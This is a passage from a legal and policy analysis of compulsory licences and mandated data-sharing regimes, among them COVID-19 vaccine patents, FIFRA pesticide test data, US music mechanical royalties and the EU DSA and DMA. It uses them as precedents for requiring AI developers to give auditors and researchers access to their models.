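In October 2020 Moderna promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic. For Moderna's own patents, this gave every manufacturer in the world roughly what a free compulsory licence would have. Nobody brought a copy of the vaccine to market during the emergency. Moderna did not share its manufacturing know-how with Afrigen, a South African company supported by the World Health Organization. Afrigen's scientists worked from public information and had made a laboratory batch by early 2022, but they still had to develop large-scale production and run trials.

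AstraZeneca licensed and transferred its process to the Serum Institute of India, which made more than a billion doses by the end of 2021. The comparison isn't exact, since the Serum Institute was already the world's largest vaccine maker and AstraZeneca's vaccine used a more familiar technology. Still, it suggests that the owner's cooperation saved more time than removing patents.

Raw materials were also scarce. In April 2021 the head of the Serum Institute publicly asked President Biden to lift American restrictions on exports of raw materials for vaccines. A patent licence or training from the patent's owner would not have supplied the bags and filters that manufacturers lacked.

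A manufacturer also needs a regulator's approval. The maker of a generic pill normally relies on the original company's trials and only has to show that its product is equivalent. Many countries have a rule, known as data exclusivity, that forbids this for several years after the original approval, even if no patent is in force. A compulsory patent licence doesn't override that rule. A manufacturer that copies a vaccine usually has to run new trials, because no laboratory test can prove that the two products will work equally well in people.

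In October 2020, India and South Africa asked the WTO to suspend the rules on trade secrets as well as patents for COVID-19 products. Ministers adopted a much narrower decision on 17 June 2022. For five years, developing countries could license patents on COVID-19 vaccines without first negotiating with the owner, and export any share of the output. They could consider the humanitarian purpose when setting the royalty. The decision also stated that test data protection must not prevent rapid approval of vaccines made under it.

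The WTO decision did not require anyone to share know-how. It also left out treatments and tests, and members failed to agree on adding them. By the time of the decision, many manufacturers had more vaccine than they could sell, and by early 2024 no country had notified the WTO that it was using the new rules. The lack of notifications doesn't show whether the same decision would have helped in 2020.

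The European Union's regulation on compulsory licensing in crises has been in force since 19 January 2026, according to Chambers' *New EU regulation on compulsory licenses in crisis or emergency situations*. It covers payment in more detail than TRIPS does. The Commission should consider what a reasonable owner and licensee would have agreed, and how much of the development cost the owner has already recovered. The preamble states that data exclusivity could prevent the use of a licence, but leaves the suspension of data exclusivity to pharmaceutical law. Any suspension should apply only to the licensee and end with the licence.

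The exemption for trade secrets is in Article 2, and the preamble also applies it to know-how. Preiss (2025), in *Trade secret guardrails toughened in EU's agreement on crisis licensing bill*, called the result a win for companies such as Pfizer and Moderna. Owners and licensees can still make their own agreements about know-how.

Article 13 might still help a licensee, because it requires both sides to refrain from "any actions or omissions that could undermine" the licensing process. ECTA (2026), a European association of trade mark specialists, asks whether a licensee could use this to obtain know-how it needs to use the patent. A court would probably say no, because Article 2 deals with disclosure expressly and Article 13 doesn't mention it. Article 13 may be more useful against an owner that actively obstructs a licensee, for example by persuading a supplier to withhold materials.

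## Pesticide safety data shared for a fee, 1972 to 1985

The EU's crisis regulation exempts trade secrets, but the United States has had a compulsory licence for confidential pesticide safety data since 1972. Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), a company can't sell a pesticide until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has registered it, and the application must be supported by tests of the product's effects on health and the environment. A federal court found in 1983 that the chemical company Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on such tests. A company that later wants to sell the same chemical can rely on an earlier applicant's tests if it offers to pay.

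The EPA already has the tests and considers them when it reviews the newcomer's application, so the newcomer never has to see them. This avoids the problem that vaccine makers had with patents, because the owner has already delivered everything the licence covers. But the licence only helps the newcomer register the chemical. The newcomer still has to work out how to make it, and needs the patent holder's permission if a patent is in force.

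### The 1978 scheme

In 1972 the Senate's agriculture committee wanted to stop the EPA from using one company's tests to support another's application without consent. The commerce committee wanted the EPA to use them freely, because repeating tests would waste money and keep small companies out. *Determining Compensation for Subsequent Use of Test Data Under FIFRA* (Coil 1986) describes the compromise, a compulsory licence that let later applicants rely on the tests but required them to pay "reasonable compensation". However, Congress excluded trade secrets, and courts decided that safety tests could qualify, so the licence hardly operated. The EPA also had to set the payment when companies disagreed, and one of its directors told Congress in 1977, "We frankly don't know how to do it."

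Congress rewrote the scheme in 1978. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the new rules in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984):

1. Exclusive use: if a pesticide contains a new active ingredient, nobody else can rely on the owner's tests without consent for ten years after the EPA first registers it.
2. Paid use: others can rely on tests submitted since 1970 if they offer to pay. This period ends fifteen years after the owner submitted the tests.
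3. Free use: anyone can rely on older tests, and on newer ones once both periods have ended.

If a company submitted tests on a new ingredient in January 1980 and the EPA registered the product in January 1982, rivals could not rely on the tests until January 1992. They would then have to pay to use the tests until January 1995, and could use them free after that.

The ten years of exclusive use were valuable because a patent lasted only seventeen years and a pesticide usually took 14 to 22 years to develop. Mobay, another pesticide company, still argued that the scheme made research unprofitable (*Mobay Chemical Corp. v. Costle*, W.D. Pa. 1981). The Supreme Court later noted that Monsanto had expanded its research since 1978. This is weak evidence because it covers one company over a few years, and the exclusive period may have encouraged research while the paid licence discouraged it.

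Congress also opened the results of health, safety and environmental tests to the public, even when they were trade secrets. The EPA had to withhold manufacturing processes and some details of inactive ingredients unless disclosure was necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk. The agency could not give the data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent. A rival that read a disclosed study still had to follow the licensing rules before using it to register a product.

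A law on frontier models could likewise make safety results public and restrict how competitors use them, but the restriction would be harder to enforce. A company needs the EPA's approval to sell a pesticide, whereas an AI developer could use a rival's published results without anyone's approval.

### Access first, payment later

The newcomer must send the owner an offer before the EPA can consider the tests, but the offer doesn't have to name a sum. If the companies haven't agreed after ninety days, either can start binding arbitration, and the EPA doesn't wait for the result. An owner that refuses to take part loses its right to payment, and a newcomer that refuses can lose its registration. EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual Chapter 10* (2021) still describes this power to cancel. Courts can overturn an award only for fraud, misrepresentation or other misconduct.

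*Cheminova A/S v. Griffin L.L.C.* (2002), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, shows how this works. In 1996 Griffin applied to sell the insecticide malathion and cited 118 studies that Cheminova had submitted. It promised to pay whatever the statute required, received its registrations in 1998 and began selling. The arbitration took about eighteen months and included testimony from sixteen witnesses. In June 2001 the arbitrators ordered Griffin to pay $13,264,090. Griffin argued that no court could enforce the award because the only remedy mentioned in the statute was cancelling a registration. The judge disagreed because cancellation would still have given Griffin three years of free use of Cheminova's data.

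Because the price is settled later, a data owner can't keep a newcomer out by arguing about it. But the newcomer takes a risk, since it has to enter the market before it knows what it will owe. An AI auditor could likewise start work before its fee for access is settled.

### Equal shares or market shares

Suppose the first company spent $4 million on tests and has 90 percent of a market worth $10 million a year. A newcomer has the other 10 percent. Later a second newcomer takes 10 percent from the first company. The cost could be divided equally or by market share:

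| Companies | Rule | First company bears | First newcomer bears | Second newcomer bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Equal shares | $2 million | $2 million | – |
| Two | Market shares | $3.6 million | $400,000 | – |
| Three | Equal shares | $1.33 million | $1.33 million | $1.33 million |
| Three | Market shares | $3.2 million | $400,000 | $400,000 |

With equal shares, the first two companies each get a refund of about $667,000 when the second newcomer pays. Until then, the first newcomer has paid the equivalent of two years of its sales, while the first company has borne a cost equal to less than three months of its own. That could keep a small company out of the market. Dividing the cost by market share is easier on small companies, but it requires a prediction of the newcomer's sales, and a newcomer that grows faster than predicted pays too little.

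Arbitrators have divided costs both equally and by market share. In the malathion case, Griffin wanted to pay less because it had a smaller market share. Cheminova replied that Griffin had an equal opportunity to compete, and the arbitrators divided the inflation-adjusted costs almost equally. Taft's *Sixth Circuit Limits Contractual Recovery of FIFRA "Data Compensation" Costs* reports that Syngenta and Drexel went through arbitration over the weedkiller atrazine and divided the costs by market share. In a 1985 dispute between FMC and Tricon, the arbitrators refused to choose between the two formulas because they doubted that two willing companies with very different sales would agree on either. If the companies did use market shares, the arbitrators wanted a forecast covering at least the years over which the industry normally writes off such costs.

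The first award under the 1978 scheme, in 1983, went well beyond sharing costs. Arbitrators ordered PPG to pay Stauffer $1,465,000, half the $2.93 million cost of tests on the corn weedkiller butylate. PPG also owed a royalty of 15 cents, adjusted for inflation, on every pound it sold for ten years, mainly because Stauffer's data had let PPG enter the market about five years sooner. Coil estimated that the royalty would come to about $14 million.

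Coil objected that a newcomer gains little from a licence if it has to pay for all the time it saves. The objection is strong here, because Stauffer's patent had expired in 1976 and the public could expect competition. In *PPG Industries, Inc. v. Stauffer Chemical Co* (1986), PPG asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia to limit the award to a share of the costs, but the judge refused. Congress had deleted the word "reasonable" and a phrase linking payment to the cost of producing the tests in 1978, and the judge concluded that it had deliberately left the method of setting payment to the arbitrators.

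The EU's chemicals law, REACH, adopted in 2006, has the default rule that FIFRA lacks. Companies registering the same substance must share tests on vertebrate animals, mainly to avoid repeating them, and must share other tests on request. They must make every effort to agree on how to divide the costs in a fair, transparent and non-discriminatory way. If they fail, the European Chemicals Agency can let the newcomer rely on the tests. An owner that provides the full study report can then claim an equal share of the cost in a national court. A 2016 regulation requires companies to itemise their costs and lets newcomers pay only for the information they need. REACH has no period of exclusive use, but the duty to pay ends after twelve years.

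The presumption in American rules on industrial chemicals is instead that companies pay in proportion to their production volumes. Either presumption gives companies a better idea of what they would owe if negotiations failed, which should make agreement easier.

Sharing costs also encourages owners to reveal them. Bayer could keep the development cost of sorafenib secret, but a pesticide company that wants half its testing costs has to prove what it spent. Cost sharing would suit safety evaluations that several companies need for products built on the same AI model, but not access to the model itself, because even a small share of the training cost could be more than a university or an auditor could pay.

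### Monsanto's lawsuit

Monsanto sued to stop the 1978 scheme. The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property only for public use and with just compensation. Monsanto argued that the EPA would be taking its property by disclosing its test data or using the data for a rival's application. The trial judge agreed and blocked the scheme, but the Supreme Court overturned that decision in 1984.

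The justices first asked whether Monsanto owned anything the government could take. They held that its test data were property to the extent that Missouri law protected them as trade secrets. A trade secret is valuable because competitors can't use it, so disclosing it or letting others use it could destroy the property even if Monsanto kept its own copy.

Whether there was a taking depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted each test:

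| Date of submission | What the government had promised | Would use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No express promise of secrecy or exclusive use | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Secrecy and exclusive use for trade secrets | Possibly, if it broke that promise and Monsanto did not receive enough compensation |
| From 1 October 1978 | Only the limited protection in the new law | No |

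For the newest tests, the Court treated registration as a voluntary exchange. Monsanto knew the terms, and if it valued secrecy more than American sales, it could choose to sell the product only abroad. For the oldest tests, the Court held that a general criminal law against officials leaking trade secrets was not a promise of confidentiality. Justice O'Connor disagreed because she thought a law with criminal penalties gave companies at least as much reason to expect secrecy as the 1972 provision, which mostly carried no such penalties.

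The Court also found that any taking would be for public use. Rival companies benefited most directly, but Congress wanted to avoid duplicate research and increase competition. Monsanto therefore could not block the scheme, even for the tests from 1972 to 1978. If another company relied on those tests, Monsanto had to seek payment through arbitration before suing the federal government for any shortfall. FIFRA provided no payment for public disclosure, so Monsanto could seek compensation for that directly from the government.

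One footnote especially relevant to audits states that if disclosure reveals that a pesticide is harmful and sales fall as a result, the owner can't claim that loss as a taking of its trade secret. The secret protects only the owner's advantage over competitors. By the same reasoning, an AI developer would have no takings claim for sales it lost because an auditor published a serious flaw.

In *Thomas v. Union Carbide Agricultural Products Co.* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the arbitration system. Data owners had argued that only judges could decide what one private company owed another. The Court reasoned that the right to payment was part of a public regulatory programme. Because Congress could have let an agency divide the costs among companies that chose to take part, it could also give the job to independent arbitrators, with limited review by the courts.

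### Existing models and future ones

Under *Monsanto*, legislators have the most freedom when they announce the terms in advance. Congress could require any developer that released a frontier model after a certain date to admit auditors, or to submit safety tests that others could use for a fee. The developer would know these terms before deciding to release the model.

It would be harder to require access to existing models. Monsanto lost on its oldest tests partly because it had already given them to the government without an express promise of secrecy. A developer that has kept its weights on its own computers has not given them to the government, and it relied on trade secret law when it paid for the training. It would therefore have a stronger claim against an order to hand over the weights than Monsanto had for its oldest tests. If officials had promised a developer confidentiality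 in exchange for early access, a later law that broke the promise would raise the same problem as Monsanto's tests from 1972 to 1978.

Congress might instead make access a condition of continuing to sell the model. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) limits that approach. A federal programme required raisin growers to set aside 47 percent of their crop for the government in one year and 30 percent in the next. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking, regardless of what the growers had expected. The government, citing *Monsanto*, argued that growers accepted the condition when they chose to sell raisins. The Court replied that selling raisins, unlike selling dangerous pesticides, was not a special benefit for which the government could demand property.

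A product's danger may not be enough to justify forcing its maker to disclose trade secrets. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that could have made the ingredients of each cigarette brand public. The lead opinion found that the right to keep selling cigarettes was not a sufficient benefit in return for the disclosure. Pesticide companies, by contrast, had received ten years of exclusive use of their data on new ingredients.

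In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that temporary access can also be a taking. California had let union organisers enter farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. But the Court cited *Monsanto* in explaining that the government can usually require reasonable health and safety inspections in exchange for a permit or registration, if the access is related to the risk and roughly proportionate to it. The ruling therefore need not threaten every law that sends outside researchers into an AI company. A safety audit would fit the inspection exception much better than a licence for a hospital or a competitor to use the model.

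*Horne* and *Cedar Point* involved crops and land, and courts may not apply their stricter rules to trade secrets. LawAI, a legal research institute, knew of no case in which a trade secret owner had won a takings claim without the usual inquiry into expectations and economic effects. An order to copy weights would still invite comparison with the raisins in *Horne*, because the developer would have to give something up permanently. Supervised tests through an API would take much less from the developer.

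In an early test, xAI, the developer of Grok, challenged a California law that has required developers since January 2026 to publish a summary of their training data. xAI argued that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (Brittain 2026, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*). The case has gone to an appeals court (IAPP, *xAI v. Bonta*). The law requires only a high-level summary, so a victory for California would not settle whether a government could order access to model weights.

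A developer that won a takings case against a federal access law would normally receive money, but the access could continue. The amount could be very large if copying the weights destroyed the model's commercial value. Taxpayers would have to pay it unless the law made licensees pay.

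## Streaming music and the blanket licence, 1995 to 2026

A company that relies on someone else's pesticide tests usually has to pay only a few data owners. A streaming service, by contrast, offers more than 100 million recordings, and until 2021 American law required it to license the song in each one separately unless it had a direct deal with the publisher.

Every recording involves two copyrights, one in the song and one in the recorded performance. Streaming services negotiate with record companies for the recordings, but for the songs they can use the compulsory licence that Congress wrote for player pianos in 1909 and extended to digital deliveries in 1995. The payment for copying a song is still called a mechanical royalty.

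### Notices for millions of songs

To use the licence, a service had to search the Copyright Office's records for the song's owner and send that owner a notice. If the records named nobody, the service could file the notice with the Office, and it owed no royalties until the owner appeared in the records. This procedure suited a record company choosing a dozen songs for an album. Adam Parness, a former head of publishing at Spotify, recalled in the panel discussion *No Advance Permission Required* (Levy, Mustico and colleagues, 2024) that services were adding 30,000 to 50,000 songs a day around 2018. At 40,000 a day, that would mean 14.6 million notices a year. The Copyright Office could not accept notices in bulk until about 2016.

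Many of the owners were also unknown. Colin Rushing, a lawyer for the services' trade association, told the panel that record companies often deliver a recording without saying who owns the song. The co-writers may not yet have agreed on their shares. Services played such songs anyway, often without a valid licence, and built up royalties they could not pay to anyone.

American courts can award up to $150,000 for each work wilfully infringed, whatever the owner lost. David Lowery, the singer of Cracker, sued Spotify in December 2015 on behalf of songwriters it had not licensed, and in 2017 Spotify agreed to settle that case and a similar one for about $43 million. At the end of 2017 Wixen, a publisher that handled songs by Tom Petty and Neil Young, sued for $1.6 billion over some 10,800 songs, or about $150,000 a song. A stream earns a songwriter a fraction of a cent, so the maximum penalty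 for missing paperwork was far larger than the royalty.

### One licence and one collecting society

Publishers, songwriters and services negotiated a replacement, which Congress passed as the Music Modernization Act of 2018. Since January 2021, a service has been able to take one blanket licence covering every song. It sends usage reports and royalties to the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), a non-profit collecting society. According to the MLC's *Annual Report 2025*, publishers and songwriters pay nothing for this. The services pay the MLC's running costs as well as the royalties.

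The Act also limited lawsuits over a service's earlier unlicensed use. An owner who sued after 1 January 2018 could recover little more than the unpaid royalties, as long as the service had tried to find the owners and handed over the money it still held. Wixen had sued three days before the deadline.

The MLC has to connect each recording with a song and each song with its owners. It keeps a public database of songs and ownership shares, which anyone can search for missing entries. The MLC's *March 2026 Royalty Distribution Recap* (2026) reports that the MLC matched nearly 84 percent of the royalties for December 2025 on the first attempt. The MLC collected $78.9 million for that month and paid out $59.6 million, plus another $13.3 million held from earlier months. Its *May 2026 Royalty Distribution Recap* (2026) lists payments still pending, including $12.9 million for recordings the MLC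 could not match to a song and $5.2 million for shares of songs that nobody had claimed.

Small publishers get the same terms as large ones and have a single place to go for payment. Under the blanket licence, the services no longer have to find the owners, but owners now have to register to be paid. Art Levy, a lawyer who represents several small publishers, told the panel that some struggle with the registration and matching, part of which they have to do by hand.

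### The unmatched money

In February 2021, the MLC announced that twenty services had transferred $424,384,787 in unmatched royalties for use from 2007 to 2020 (MLC, 2021). At the rates the Copyright Royalty Board later made final, the total was about $397 million, according to the MLC's *Looking One Year Ahead*. The MLC has matched over $317 million of this to songs and paid out over $229 million. About $80 million therefore remains unmatched, and about $88 million more has been matched but not yet paid to the songs' owners.

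The services also decided how much to hand over. The rules let Spotify subtract its own estimate of what it had paid owners in settlements. The MLC's *Historical Royalties* (2026) shows that the MLC has already distributed more for the earliest rate period than Spotify transferred, so Spotify must have overestimated how much it had paid in settlements.

Blanket-licence royalties that stay unclaimed will eventually go to other copyright owners. The MLC plans to divide them, with interest, in proportion to the royalties it has already paid for each service. The first distribution, due in 2027, will cover January 2021. BMI's *Review Your Songs Today To See if You're Eligible for Royalties* puts the unclaimed amount for that month at less than $7 million. At $7 million, a publisher that had received a fifth of the matched royalties would get about $1.4 million, even though it probably owns few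 of the unclaimed songs.

This gives the largest publishers a reason not to look very hard for missing owners, and publishers hold ten of the fourteen voting seats on the MLC's board. So far the MLC's record doesn't suggest that it has neglected the search. The Act would have allowed it to distribute the money much earlier, but it kept trying to match royalties to their owners instead. The sum at stake for one month is small compared with the more than $4 billion the MLC has paid out since 2021, though a songwriter who never registers still loses everything they are owed.

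### Setting a price without a market

The Copyright Royalty Judges, who also divide the cable royalties, set song royalty rates for five years at a time. They used to weigh several policy goals, including a fair return for songwriters and minimal disruption to the industry. The Music Modernization Act instead requires them to estimate the rate a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on.

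Songs have been under a compulsory licence in the United States since 1909, so there is hardly any free market in song rights to observe there. Publishers point to the record companies, which negotiate with the same services and get far more. But a service needs both the recording and the song, so what the record companies get now doesn't show how they and the publishers would divide the money if both could refuse to license.

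The process is also slow. After an appeal, services had until February 2024 to correct their payments for a rate period that began in January 2018. Kerry Mustico, a lawyer for the publishers' trade association (NMPA), told the panel that most private deals in the industry last only a year or two. The judges adopted the current streaming rates from a 2022 settlement.

Music Business Worldwide's *Here's exactly what Amazon, Spotify, Apple and other streaming services want to pay songwriters* (2026) sets out the formula. For an ordinary music subscription:

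1. The service calculates a percentage of its revenue, 15.3 percent in 2026 and 15.35 percent in 2027.
2. It then calculates 26.2 percent of what it pays record companies, or $1.10 per subscriber a month, and takes the lower amount.
3. It owes songwriters and publishers whichever of these two results is higher.
4. It subtracts what it pays separately for the right to perform the songs. The rest is the mechanical royalty, which can't be less than 60 cents per subscriber.

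The second step protects songwriters if a service cuts its prices or gives subscriptions away. For music sold in a bundle with other products, only the music's share of the revenue counts, the rate is 24.5 percent of record company payments with no $1.10 cap, and the minimum is 33 cents.

### Spotify's audiobooks

In March 2024 Spotify began reporting its main American subscription, Premium, as a bundle because it now included 15 hours of audiobooks a month. The MLC sued in May, alleging that the change had nearly halved the revenue used to calculate royalties (Burnson, Carman and Blumberg, 2024).

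Premium then cost $10.99 a month, and Spotify sold a separate audiobook plan for $9.99. Dividing the bundle's revenue in proportion to those prices gives music 10.99 ÷ (10.99 + 9.99), or 52 percent. The table below uses the 2024 rate of 15.2 percent and assumed Spotify payments per subscriber of $5.50 to record companies and 70 cents for performance rights.

| Per subscriber, per month | Music subscription | Bundle |
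|---|---|---|
| Revenue counted as music | $10.99 | $5.76 |
| 15.2% of that revenue | $1.67 | $0.88 |
| Amount based on record company payments | $1.10 | $1.35 |
| Owed for songs (the higher amount) | $1.67 | $1.35 |
| Mechanical royalty after performance payments | $0.97 | $0.65 |

The revenue base falls by 48 percent and the mechanical royalty by a third. The royalty would fall much further without the calculation based on record company payments, which Spotify can't reduce by calling its product a bundle.

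Judge Analisa Torres dismissed the MLC's lawsuit in January 2025, ruling that audiobooks were a separate product with "more than token value" and that Premium therefore met the definition of a bundle. She later let the MLC file a new complaint, which it did in October 2025. The MLC now argues mainly that $9.99 is too high a value for the audiobooks (Boles, 2026, *Spotify kept $592m via audiobook bundling, column says*). Spotify replied that most competing services cost at least as much, and that even the cheapest one the MLC cited, at $7.95, would raise royalties only slightly. In the example, valuing the audiobooks at $7.95 gives 97 cents under the revenue calculation, still less than $1.35, so the royalty would not change. The MLC's first argument, that Premium was not a bundle, was worth much more.

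The MLC has not yet been able to revive that argument. Hypebot's *Spotify and The MLC Both Score Wins in Latest Royalty Ruling* reports that on 1 September 2026 Torres refused to let it appeal before the rest of the case ends. She also rejected Spotify's defence that the MLC had unfairly singled it out. The claim about the value of the audiobooks is still pending. Boles reports that Spotify put its maximum extra liability at about €256 million for the sixteen months to June 2025, before penalties and interest. The NMPA estimated in June 2026 that the change had cost songwriters and publishers $480 million since 2024.

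Parness blamed the rate-setting process, because the judges' rules have to anticipate every product for five years, whereas in a private negotiation a service would describe its new product and ask for a discount. Rushing answered that people dispute private contracts too, and that the publishers had accepted these rules in a settlement. Both are right, but a publisher could have refused to renew a private deal. Several large publishers have since signed direct licences with Spotify, partly to cover other rights such as music videos.

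Cable law is stricter because it counts the price of any other package that subscribers must buy first. A royalty based on an AI developer's revenue would need a similar rule, since developers often sell models as part of office software or cloud services.

### Rates for 2028 to 2032

In October 2026 the two sides filed their proposals for the next five years of streaming. Spotify, Apple, Google and Pandora want to keep the 2027 rates, and Amazon wants to cut the main percentage to 13.4 percent. The publishers and songwriters want the highest of 20 percent of revenue, 40 percent of record company payments, $2.40 per subscriber or 0.4 cents per play. In the Spotify example, their proposal would come to at least $2.40, compared with $1.67 for an ordinary subscription. The per-subscriber and per-play amounts would not depend on how a service described its revenue.

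These figures are bargaining positions. In the previous round, Spotify first proposed 10.5 percent and the publishers 20, and they settled almost exactly halfway between the two.

CDs, vinyl records and downloads still have a fixed rate per copy. For 2026, the Copyright Royalty Board's *Cost of Living Adjustment to Royalty Rates and Terms* (2025) sets it at 13.1 cents a song or 2.52 cents a minute, whichever is more. The rate per song rises to 13.6 cents in 2027, according to Newsroom America's *US Copyright Royalty Judges Announce 3.9% Cost-of-Living Increase* (2026). Adjusted for inflation, 13.1 cents is worth about a fifth of what two cents was worth in 1913, and no more than the 1978 rate was worth at the time.

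The rate had stood at 9.1 cents since 2006 when publishers and record companies asked to freeze it again for 2023 to 2027. The judges refused in the Copyright Royalty Board's *Determination of Royalty Rates and Terms for Making and Distributing Phonorecords* (2022), after songwriters objected that the same corporations owned the largest record companies and the largest publishers. A low royalty does little harm to such a corporation, because one of its divisions saves what another loses, but an independent songwriter earns less. The parties then proposed 12 cents, with annual increases for inflation.

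In June 2026 they proposed to continue those terms until 2032. Two participants that did not sign, the Songwriters Guild of America and Word Collections, argued in their *Objection to Proposed Subpart B Settlement* (2026) that the rate would drop back to 12 cents in 2028. That looks like a misreading, because the NMPA's *Motion to Adopt Settlement of Statutory Royalty Rates and Terms* (2026) keeps the existing formula, which adjusts 12 cents for all inflation since November 2022.

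Their other objection is stronger. By their calculation, 9.1 cents in 2006 was worth 13.6 cents by the end of 2022, so the 12-cent rate started too low, and every later increase preserves the gap. Starting from 13.6 cents would give about 15.4 cents in 2027. But AIMP (2026), which represents independent publishers, supports the settlement, so it is not just a deal between divisions of the same corporations. The judges can reject the settlement for those who did not sign it if they find that it isn't a reasonable basis for setting rates.

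### Internet radio

Webcasters, which stream music as a radio station does, use recordings under a compulsory licence and hold separate licences to perform the songs. Congress gave owners of recordings a digital performance right in 1995, subject to a compulsory licence that it extended to webcasters in 1998. The judges set these rates too, although some come from settlements. For example, the Copyright Royalty Board (2026) adopted a settlement that sets rates for college stations from 2026 to 2030.

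Under the licence, a webcaster can play at most three songs from one album and four by one artist in any three hours. It can't publish its playlist in advance or let listeners choose a particular song. These limits protect the record companies' main business, because a listener who could hear any song on demand would have less reason to buy it or pay for a subscription. A service that wants to offer songs on demand has to negotiate with the record companies.

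The boundary between on-demand and other services has caused disputes. Record companies argued that Launch Media's personalised stations, which chose songs based on each listener's ratings, were on-demand. A federal appeals court disagreed in 2009 because listeners still could not predict what they would hear.

The song licence has no comparable limits on how often or in what order a service plays a song. The royalty is the owner's only protection against lost sales, so a rate set too low costs the owner more than it would under the webcasting licence, which leaves the owner its most valuable market. Kristelia García, a law professor on the 2024 panel, suggested that a licence for AI training could likewise set different rates for different kinds of use.

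## Legal duties to share platform and search data, 2022 to 2026

Compulsory licences gave webcasters and cable companies permission to use recordings and broadcasts they could already obtain. Two EU laws from 2022 go further by requiring large internet companies to hand over data from their own servers. The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers access to data from the largest platforms, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) gives Google's competitors access to its search data. In 2025, an American court ordered Google to share similar data. These duties are the closest existing equivalents to mandated access to a closed AI model.

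### Who counts as a vetted researcher

The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40(4), these companies must give vetted researchers non-public data, but only for research on "systemic risks" in the EU or on what the companies do about them. Systemic risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health or children. Researchers could use this access to study how a recommendation system affects teenagers' mental health, but not to do market research for an advertiser.

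*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, declare that they have no commercial interest in the project, disclose its funding and promise to publish the results free of charge. They must also explain why they need the data and how they will protect them. Approval covers one project, so a researcher who wants different data for another study must apply again.

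Researchers can't easily request data they don't know about, so each platform has to publish a catalogue of the data it holds. Researchers can also ask for data that isn't in the catalogue. The Commission's examples include the data behind personalised recommendations, records of changes to content moderation systems, and the results of pre-launch tests of new features.

### From application to data

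1. The researcher applies through an EU portal. A national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, decides on the application. It is the one in the country where the platform has its EU base, although the researcher can apply through the coordinator at home. Ireland's media regulator is responsible for Meta, Google, TikTok and X.
2. Within 80 working days, the coordinator either sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data or tells the researcher why it can't. It can take longer if it gives reasons.
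3. The request sets the start and end dates of access and the security conditions. The coordinator publishes a summary.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and the coordinator then has 15 days to decide.
5. A platform that disagrees with the decision has five working days to propose mediation, at its own expense. The coordinator can decline. Otherwise mediation must start within 20 working days and end within another 40.

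If every stage takes its full time, the procedure lasts 145 working days plus 30 calendar days, or nearly eight months, and the platform can still go to court. A sociologist studying several years of social media posts can probably wait that long, but an AI developer might replace a model before a safety researcher gets access to it. A similar law for AI would therefore need a faster procedure or a duty to keep old versions available.

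### Trade secrets and security

A platform can ask for changes only if it does not have the data or if sharing them may create a significant risk to the security of its service or to confidential information such as trade secrets. Either way, it must propose another means of access or other data that would serve the research. According to the European Commission, commercial considerations can justify tighter security but not automatic refusal. The EU's crisis regulation on patents, by contrast, exempts trade secrets altogether.

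For sensitive data, the coordinator can require a secure processing environment, which the platform or another company may run. Researchers analyse the data there without taking a copy. The operator must give each researcher a separate login, keep records of access and provide enough computing power for the project. The platform can't forbid standard analytical tools or add its own rules on deleting data unless the coordinator's request includes them.

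Structured access to an AI model could work the same way. But Article 40 provides for no fee, which is reasonable for records a platform already has and less so for experiments that occupy an AI developer's chips for weeks.

### Enforcement against X

Researchers could not apply for non-public data until 29 October 2025, three years after the DSA became law. *Time To Deliver* (Seiling, Ohme and colleagues, 2025) described the Commission's procedural rules as the last missing piece. A decision on an application filed on the first day would have been due in late February 2026, so researchers have had little time to get data this way and publish a study.

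The first enforcement concerned another part of Article 40, which lets researchers collect information already public on a platform, such as posts and view counts. They don't need a coordinator's approval for this, and researchers at non-profit groups can use it too. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made the process too burdensome and often left researchers with incomplete data.

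On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). X's terms of service had barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves, and its application process for data access had put unnecessary obstacles in their way. The fine also covered X's paid blue check marks and its archive of advertisements. Researchers could see the public material on X, but the company's terms stopped them from studying it systematically, a problem that also arises under AI developers' terms of use.

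### Search data for competitors in Europe

Search engines use data on which results people click to improve their results. If Europeans type an unusual query 100 times a month, a search engine with 90 percent of the market receives it about 90 times, while a competitor with 2 percent receives it about twice and gets very little data from it. Google has had more than 90 percent of the European market for decades.

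The DMA imposes special duties on a few very large companies, which it calls gatekeepers. Unlike in *Magill*, no one has to prove an abuse first. Google is the only gatekeeper for search, and Article 6(11) requires it to share anonymised data on queries, clicks, views and rankings with other search engines on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

Google's first offer to share search data removed 90 to 100 percent of unique queries and excluded AI chatbots, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026). Hardly any competitors took it up. After two years of talks, the Commission set detailed terms itself on 16 July 2026.

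Chatbots that search the web now qualify to receive Google's search data. An applicant needs an average of at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must also have operated there for two years or, if it is younger, have raised more than €50 million. These thresholds stop someone from setting up a shell company to obtain the data, but they also exclude promising start-ups with little money. Google can turn away companies that are under EU sanctions or controlled by a country that poses a serious security risk.

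A chatbot company may use the data to find and rank web pages, but not to train general-purpose AI models, profile consumers for advertising, or systematically copy Google's results. Breaches would be hard to detect from outside, because a chatbot's answers rarely reveal what its developer trained it on. The licensee must therefore keep the data separate from its other datasets and pass an independent audit before it receives any data, again within six months, and every year after that.

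The data arrive at least seven days after the searches, and each licensee can receive them for at most five years. The Commission expects both limits to encourage licensees to develop their own technology. Google has until January 2027 to start sharing, so it is too early to see any effect on competition.

### The American search remedy

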